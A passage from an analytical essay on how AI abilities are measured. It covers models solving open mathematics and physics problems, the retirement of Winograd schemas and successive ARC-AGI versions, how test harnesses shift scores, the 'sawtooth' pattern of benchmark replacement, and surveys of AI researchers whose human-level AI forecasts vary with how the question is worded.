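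It also asked how anyone could expect models to write complex code or coordinate several tools if they couldn't reliably carry out steps themselves. This was effectively a prediction, and it was wrong. People who can't follow a simple procedure usually can't write good software, but models proved much better at writing programs than at carrying out a program's steps themselves. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that the errors in carrying out the steps were also avoidable. They asked a small model for one move at a time, took a vote among several answers, and solved the puzzle for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Because their software divided up the task, the result shows that step-by-step errors can be corrected, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could have planned the work.

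### Open problems

A model may already have seen the answers to school maths problems and puzzles. Open research problems are a better test of whether models only repeat what they have read, because there is no existing answer to memorise.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the preceding few months. djbinder recalls that a few years earlier people had mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. They were right about multiplication, but those failures were a poor guide to what the models would be able to prove. The critics were misled by the assumption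 that models would master easy tasks before hard ones, which Dreyfuss and Raux found people making in their experiments.

These results also count against the idea that models succeed by brute search, as Deep Blue did. Search is best suited to finding counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 were counterexamples.

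The models still fail at most of the problems they try. OpenAI's model got results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in eleven, and Leech and colleagues note that more than a third of those results were not full solutions. But few mathematicians could solve one in eleven of the major open problems across all of mathematics.

The strongest remaining form of the parrot claim is that models recombine known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that two of OpenAI's solutions use one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He writes that the problems "could not be farther apart" and calls the solutions deeply creative. He also describes mathematicians as people who apply a few tricks again and again, so recombination can't distinguish the model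 from a mathematician. The Riemann hypothesis is also not obscure, which is how the critics in the Nature exchange had described some problems that AI solved earlier.

A proof of an open problem looks like reasoning by the 2024 definition of Mirzadeh and colleagues, because it consists of logical steps towards a goal that nobody has reached before. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The definition is about the process and a proof is only its product, but a new proof should still carry some weight, because the definition requires novelty in order to rule out memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues were writing about the models of 2024, so they don't need to retract anything.

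*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. Many of the specialists had taken a problem from one of their recent papers and changed a condition so that the published answer no longer applied. *GSM-Symbolic* altered school maths problems in a similar way.

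OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, correctly answered 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under three dollars. Without web access it solved 46. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but they asked the specialists to check, and the mistakes turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions. Each system ran only once, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

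Some of the failures were the kind Mirzadeh and colleagues had described. One problem adapted a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its formulas, which hold only in five dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, once used the starting conditions from a relevant paper even though the question specified different ones. Astra, working offline, answered that two solvable problems were impossible. So current models still sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked, but the best ones do it rarely, even on problems that most physicists couldn't attempt.

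Chandra and colleagues graded only the answers, which can be correct even when the arguments behind them are bad. *PHYRD* (2026) tested models on 106 problems that require rederiving published results or extending them to altered conditions. It found that the remaining failures involved missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra.

### Criteria that no score can meet

The Apple group cited Searle's Chinese room to explain why solving a puzzle with tools wouldn't show understanding. But the man in that room, who gives perfect answers without understanding them, could also solve the Tower of Hanoi by following rules, without tools. If Searle is right, the models wouldn't have understood the puzzles even if they had solved them all, so the collapse in their performance is no further evidence against understanding. If the collapse is evidence against reasoning, then success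 on the same puzzles would have been evidence for it.

Richardson and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by not basing their case on scores. They hold that intelligence is the process of trying, failing and revising, and that the finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. The idea draws on a distinction from the 1980s between systems that give the same outputs and systems that also compute them in the same way. They list seven features of the process, including persisting over time, tolerating uncertainty, deciding which problems are worth solving and answering to other people, and propose auditing both people and machines for these features.

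A machine could meet this criterion, but it has odd results. They describe a slime mould that builds efficient transport networks as going through the same cycle of trial and revision. Their most testable claim about current AI is that no agent frames the problem it is solving. The physicists have a similar impression. Chandra and colleagues write that agents have no "taste" in problems, dwell on details people find dull when asked to invent new problems, and seldom switch to an easier related problem when stuck. They add that they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

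Chandra and colleagues also describe a change in what their own field values. Physics has long selected students by how well they solve set problems, in olympiads, admissions tests and qualifying exams. Now that agents solve such problems better than nearly anyone, they stress that calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question, and they expect taste and vision to matter more. This is an instance of the AI effect, and here it seems justified. Students who calculated well usually had, or could acquire, the other skills, so the exams were a reasonable guide to who would become a good physicist. By October 2026 agents could do the calculations but hadn't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, which is some evidence that the exams don't predict the same thing for machines.

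## How AI benchmarks have been replaced, and what that does to trends

Benchmarks are for comparing machines, so once the best machines all score near the top of one, researchers replace it with a harder one. This is usually sensible, but it makes progress hard to follow because scores start again near zero with each new test. Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI were both replaced this way, and their designers wrote down what they thought before and after machines succeeded.

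### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", they know just as quickly that "it" means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque collected pairs of sentences like this and named them after Terry Winograd, who had published one in 1972. Levesque proposed them as a better test than Turing's, most fully in a 2012 paper with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis.

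The two sentences in a Winograd schema differ by a word or two that changes what a pronoun such as "it" refers to, so grammar can't settle the answer. Each question used one sentence of a pair, chosen at random, so a trick such as always picking the nearer noun would work only half the time. The proposers also ruled out pairs that word associations could solve. For example, they would reject a sentence about a racecar and a school bus in which one "was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining questions seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an object won't fit in a container smaller than itself. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that in 2011 it still seemed reasonable to suppose that a machine would need common sense to answer them, as people do.

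Some of their colleagues doubted the challenge from the start. Hofstadter emailed Davis in February 2011 to predict that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

At the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun questions, where guessing would get about half. In 2018 the language model BERT did no better than guessing on a version of the Winograd schemas. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team had reached 90.1% by November. People score between 92% and 96% in most studies.

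The team that reached 90.1% had trained its model on WinoGrande, a much larger replacement test it had built itself. The team paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences and then filtered out the easy ones. The language model RoBERTa turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the team trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. Sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right were candidates for removal, since they probably contained an association that gave away the answer, such as the one between rock climbing and being strong. After repeated rounds, 12,282 sentences remained. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the new test, while people scored 94%.

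Part of that gap comes from how the items were selected. Removing shortcuts is a good idea, but discarding the items a machine finds easy lowers its score even if it is no less able than before. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no twin and so had lost Levesque's protection against simple tricks. They also found badly written items, including one that said the tablecloths were square and then asked whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By 2021 a system had scored 91.3% on WinoGrande, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses in the criteria for one of its AI questions.

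In 2022, the proposers and their co-authors wrote that the challenge came naturally to people and was easy to score but had failed as a test of common sense. Like the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, they had expected machines to work the way people do. They openly withdrew their own criterion after machines met it. The objection they came to accept is more credible because Hofstadter and others had made it eight years before any machine succeeded.

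Their evidence that machines still lacked common sense has held up less well. They pointed to the nonsensical answers that language models gave at the time, and suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original schemas without special training, and its successors know a great deal about the everyday facts the schemas rely on. A high score in 2019 may have been a fair early sign of common sense, even though it was poor proof of it.

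### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to fit his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, so its puzzles have to be new to whoever takes the test. One puzzle from the public set shows black grids with green lines. The solved grids are the same, except that every black area the green lines completely enclose is yellow.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark, wants tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It argues that people can do these tasks without special training, so a machine that fails them lacks some ordinary ability. Puzzles that current AI solves easily have little value under this rule, so a new version starts with low scores by design.

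| Version | What it asks for | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024); 98.5% (several models, 2026) |
| 2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules at once | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025); 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| 3 (March 2026) | Learn an unknown game by playing it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

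For the first five years, training larger models on more text did little to raise scores on version 1 of ARC-AGI, though it was improving language models on almost everything else. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores jumped in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 used a lot of computing power to reason about each puzzle before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported this result and announced version 2, which it described as easy for humans and harder for AI.

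Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a click, and has to work out what they do and what counts as winning. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no text, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

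The score measures how few moves a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h moves and the machine takes a, the level earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on credit for beating people. A machine that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. To save money, the testers stop a model after about five times the human number, so even a model that finished every level at the last moment would score only about 4%. A low score can therefore come from failing to learn a game or from learning it slowly.

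The human score of 100% means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered keeping it if at least two of them finished all its levels, though six or more finished many of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games by the same formula. OpenAI had a reason to make the human bar look lower, but its estimate used ARC Prize's own records of play. Even so, the gap in March 2026 was very large, with AI models scoring under 1% against perhaps half for the average tester.

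The tasks have also become harder for people, and "easy for humans" now covers tasks that take several minutes. An average puzzle took people about 30 seconds in version 1 and about five minutes in version 2, while the median successful attempt at a version 3 game took just over eight minutes.

### What the test setup changes

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, had scored 7.8% on version 3. Its staff found two causes in the official test setup, or harness, which is the software around a model during a test. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

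OpenAI then ran the model with the settings it uses in its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The effect was even larger for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. It still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", so keeping earlier reasoning seems to have mattered more than reasoning longer. It needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected move counts to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that they no longer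 did.

Changing the setup can also reverse a ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup, with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With adapted setups, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 100% to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

ARC Prize's launch paper said that official scores would use no harness, because a future AGI shouldn't need special help. ARC Prize now publishes scores both with and without one. The change doesn't clearly lower the bar, because people who take the test remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a setup that erases a model's thoughts was never a close match for the human test. The adapted setup also contains no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting that providers might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly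 reported."

ARC Prize has better grounds for distrusting software written with the games in mind. In its own trials, a setup built by Duke University researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the higher score partly reflected the researchers' work. The contest entries raise the same problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that works offline and saves the rules it has confirmed to files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for version 3, which Frieder credits to many separate choices in design and training.

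### What a full score proves, and the next test

When ARC Prize launched version 3, it said that saturating the test wouldn't be proof of AGI, and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra saturated it. Its reason was that the games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of what people do. Gary Marcus, who had co-written both the verdict on Winograd schemas and the reply in the Nature exchange, also wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the result was great and impressive but not proof of AGI. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

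This position is consistent, since an ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being enough. But it limits how much weight ARC Prize can put on failures. ARC Prize published version 3 scores to help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. If a score under 1% was good evidence that models were far from it, a score near 100% must be some evidence that they are closer. ARC Prize accepts this and calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation.

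It also kept the same definition of AGI, the ability to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, and replaced only the benchmark each time. By the standards for an honest revision, it did well to state before the result that passing the benchmark wouldn't settle whether a system was AGI.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will test invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. In September the foundation said it was looking for ways to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. A test of invention could be hard to reconcile with the old rule that the tests should be easy for ordinary people. It could still be easy for them if it involves the kind of invention they already do, such as finding a way to carry too much shopping. If it requires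 ideas that most people couldn't produce, most people will fail it.

### Good reasons to retire a test

There is a strong case for replacing benchmarks, first because they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models since June 2026, ten models all score exactly 98.5% on version 1. On version 2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%. Two of them, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, appeared on the same day and tied on version 1 but differed by 65 points on version 3.

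Another reason is contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI had trained the first version of o3 on 75% of the version 1 dataset. The official scores come from private puzzles, but keeping puzzles private protects a test less than it used to. The launch paper for version 3 explains how a developer could have a model write and solve millions of new puzzles in the same style, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then differ little from those the model had trained on.

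ARC Prize believes that practice on similar material raised models' scores on versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, referred to the numbers by the colours ARC-AGI assigns them, though the instructions hadn't mentioned colours or the benchmark. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but not how much of its score came from practice.

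Practice on old puzzles is unlikely to explain the gains on version 3. Its private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, and models' scores still rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. However, developers could have trained on games of the same general kind.

The last reason is poor construct validity, meaning that a test doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Critics can easily misuse this reason, but researchers had evidence for it in the case of the Winograd schemas. They showed that simple word patterns were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, and that scores fell under stricter evaluation.

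### The sawtooth

Even when there are good reasons to replace each test, the series of tests misleads people. Suppose that the best AI system gains two units of ability every year. A system scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 88% when its ability is two units higher, and 98% when it is four units higher. It scores 12% when its ability is two units lower and 2% when it is four units lower. Suppose also that researchers release a test that the best system almost completely fails, then release a new one when the best system reaches 98%.

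| Year | Ability | Test A (difficulty 4) | Test B (difficulty 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | |
| 3 | 6 | 88% | |
| 4 | 8 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | over 99% | 12% |
| 6 | 12 | over 99% | 50% |
| 7 | 14 | over 99% | 88% |
| 8 | 16 | over 99% | 98% |

On a graph, the machines' score on the newest test climbs, drops to 2% when a new test replaces the old one in year 4, and climbs again. People score 100% on both tests, so the gap between people and machines is 98 points in both year 0 and year 4. Comparing only these gaps would miss four years of steady progress.

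The opposite mistake is just as easy to make while the score is rising. Between years 1 and 3, it rises by 38 points a year. Someone who extended that trend from year 3 would expect full marks in about four months, and if they treated the test as a measure of general intelligence, they would expect AGI at the same time. The forecast depends on when in the benchmark's cycle someone makes it.

People have made the first mistake with ARC-AGI. In 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated the existence of problems that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and slow progress on them, as strong enough evidence against very near-term AGI, with the 3% as its first example. Eighteen months later, the score was 95.8%. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous. Less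 than two months later, a successor scored 62.7% on the same setup.

Neither of these writers was necessarily wrong about AGI, because a test that people pass and machines fail is a good reason to say that machines aren't yet generally intelligent. But the gap between people and machines at the test's release tells us very little about how long machines will take to get there, because it mostly reflects the designers' choice of a test that machines fail.

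How long each test lasts is more informative. Version 1 took about five years to reach 85%. Version 2 took at most fifteen months, because Claude Fable 5 had passed that mark by June 2026. Version 3 took about six months on the adapted setup, though by early December no model had reached 85% on the standard one. The tests are lasting less and less time. One explanation is faster progress. Another is that more people are working on the tests, since 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020 and 8,466 entered the two contests of 2026. Some versions may also have been harder than others for the machines that existed when they were designed.

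### Rulers that don't start again

The table also suggests a remedy, because in year 4 the same system takes both tests. It is four units above the difficulty of A and four units below that of B, so B must be eight units harder, and the two graphs can be joined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

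$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The example above uses this formula with α equal to 1. Epoch estimates these values by finding the ones that best fit all the scores, which works as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark. A new test then extends the trend line instead of resetting it to zero.

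The formula gives each model a single number, so it assumes that abilities rise together, an assumption Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. If a model is far ahead in mathematics but behind in learning new games, its index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch has included. The units have no meaning outside the index, and no value of C marks human level, so the index can show that progress is speeding up but not how far models are from that level.

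It also carries over any flaws in the scores. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 62.7% on version 3 with one setup and 98.6% with the other. If α were 1, those two scores would give capability estimates 3.7 units apart, or nearly two years of progress at the rate in the example.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures models in a unit anyone can understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. In 2025 it published results for about 170 tasks, most of them in software. A model usually does well on tasks that take people a few minutes and badly on tasks that take them a day. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures, much like Epoch's, with the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet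 had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025, and METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A scale based on how long tasks take people doesn't reset when machines master its tasks, because a four-hour task is still a four-hour task. METR can add longer tasks without changing the unit, but it has to find them and time people on them, which is slow and expensive when a task lasts for weeks. In February 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its tasks were nearly saturated. Estimates on this kind of scale become imprecise at the top, which is at least easier to notice than a score that drops back to zero only because the benchmark changed.

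The horizon also describes only one kind of work. The month after METR estimated its horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games take people about eight minutes. The setup partly explains the low score, but the contrast is still large, so a horizon in hours of software work doesn't translate into hours of other tasks. A 50% success rate is also much lower than an employer would want, and horizons for 80% success are several times shorter. Tasks that a computer can mark are also tidier than most real projects.

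In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors proposed measuring AI against a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A score of 100% would mean matching that adult, a target set in advance, so nobody would have to invent another test to find out whether a system had reached it.

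Extrapolating from these percentages is unreliable because the last points may be much harder or much easier to gain than the first. The score rose by about one point a month between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But GPT-5 scored nothing for storing new long-term memories, so a single advance in memory could add ten points at once, and without one the score could stall at 90% for years.

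Equal weights are a convention, and different weights would have given the two models different scores. The scale also ignores anything beyond the level of an educated adult, so a system that proves new theorems earns no more for mathematics than one that does well on the tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that developers can hide a missing ability behind another one, for instance by using a very large working memory in place of long-term learning. The dispute over version 3's setup is similar, since a running summary lets a model carry on as if it remembered. The scorer has to decide whether a summary counts as memory, and that decision can move the score by several points.

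## Surveys of AI researchers under different definitions

Repeating a question in the same words also keeps the definition fixed from one survey to the next. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each survey it has reported results for asked about two definitions of human-level AI, and the forecasts for the two differ by decades.

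### One survey, two dates

In October 2023 the group invited everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. It sent invitations to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would be no more inclined to reply than others. Researchers with first degrees from Asia replied less often than average and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

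*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." FAOL is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable," and an occupation is automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

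Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, so neither date is a typical researcher's answer. Averaging the years themselves would have been misleading because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, which brings the mean raw answer for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

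In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the dates from three waves.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the even-odds date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. The wait until that date fell from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL, a drop of a little over a third in each case. The larger shift for FAOL therefore doesn't show that researchers changed their minds far more about jobs than about tasks.

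AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon". In early 2026, RAND still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### Why the gap is a finding

Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents put it 69 years later. The survey assigned questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking optimists about tasks and pessimists about jobs. The difference in wording changed the forecast about five times as much as the fourteen months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when the HLMI forecast shifted by 13 years.

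Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had also estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The jobs respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own field, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

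Another possible cause is that some people read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the wording excluded this. RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, contains this misreading, describing FAOL as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment."

Answers to a separate question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. At the same rate of progress, the typical area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in one area of AI is much less than automating all human work.

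The HLMI date fits poorly with some other answers too. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, which is three years later than their date for machines that do every task better than people. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because human workers mostly fail at such problems as well. The mathematical date already looks too late, because an Anthropic employee used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. That proof may not strictly count, because the survey question specified no further human input. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, though they did better than superforecasters, people with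 excellent records at predicting world events.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years. The first group put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two estimates with equal weight.

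*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, which show the inconsistency more directly. Among people who named years, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. According to RAND's review, framing usually shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

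Both halves of the sample read the same definition, so a dispute about what HLMI means can't explain the difference. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from cues in the question. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate answers.

Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two more framings of a single question and combining the answers, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The argument is that one number will be widely cited whatever the researchers intend. Of seven papers Adamczewski found that cited either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. However, the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a combined date in the middle describes hardly anyone's view.

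### One name for several bars

The term HLMI predates the AI Impacts surveys, and its earlier definition was easier to meet. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, asked four groups when machines would be able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human." They avoided established terms such as AGI to keep the questionnaire from being associated with a particular camp. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people asked replied, and that their median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, the median was 2050.

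Müller and Bostrom later had doubts about their own wording. One expert replied that they couldn't tell what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. A machine that could do only the few dozen most common jobs might replace most workers without being able to do most kinds of job.

The AI Impacts definition made this standard stricter by changing "most" to "every" and requiring machines to be both better and cheaper than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, warned that earlier surveys often used less demanding definitions and so should give earlier dates.

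A more recent survey defined HLMI in a third way, as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task. This definition leaves out physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and it doesn't mention cost. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had made forecasts for 2025 expected HLMI in this sense by 2030. The respondents were also a different group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040 and fear terrible consequences.

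The newest definition is the most detailed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote in the same post describes the bar as beating "the top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.

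| Survey | Bar | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | HLMI: every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI: 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk job, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

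The last date needs adjusting because it assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast, which reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. This moves the date for even odds to the late 2050s.

### Changes that never happened

Someone who remembers 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI and then comes across 2116 could conclude that the experts have pushed it back by 69 years. Both numbers come from the same survey in the same month. Mixing waves makes things worse:

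- HLMI in 2022 against FAOL in 2023 shows a delay of 56 years, although both dates had moved earlier.
- FAOL in 2022 against HLMI in 2023 shows an advance of 117 years, nine times the real shift in HLMI.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that experts outside AI companies are dramatically more conservative about AGI, and gave the 2116 date as an example. The commenter correctly described it as the date for automating all human jobs, but didn't mention that the same survey gave 2047 for machines that do every task.

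Comparing surveys because they use the same term is just as misleading. The forecast for HLMI went from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which suggests that researchers became slightly more pessimistic during a decade of rapid progress. A fairer comparison uses people who answered in the same way. The most cited authors surveyed in 2013 gave a median of 2050 for machines that could handle most professions. The 2023 researchers who answered with a number of years gave a median of 20, or about 2043, for machines that could do every task. The forecast moved about seven years earlier even though the later definition was more demanding. The two groups are too different, and the earlier one too small, to show how much researchers changed their minds.

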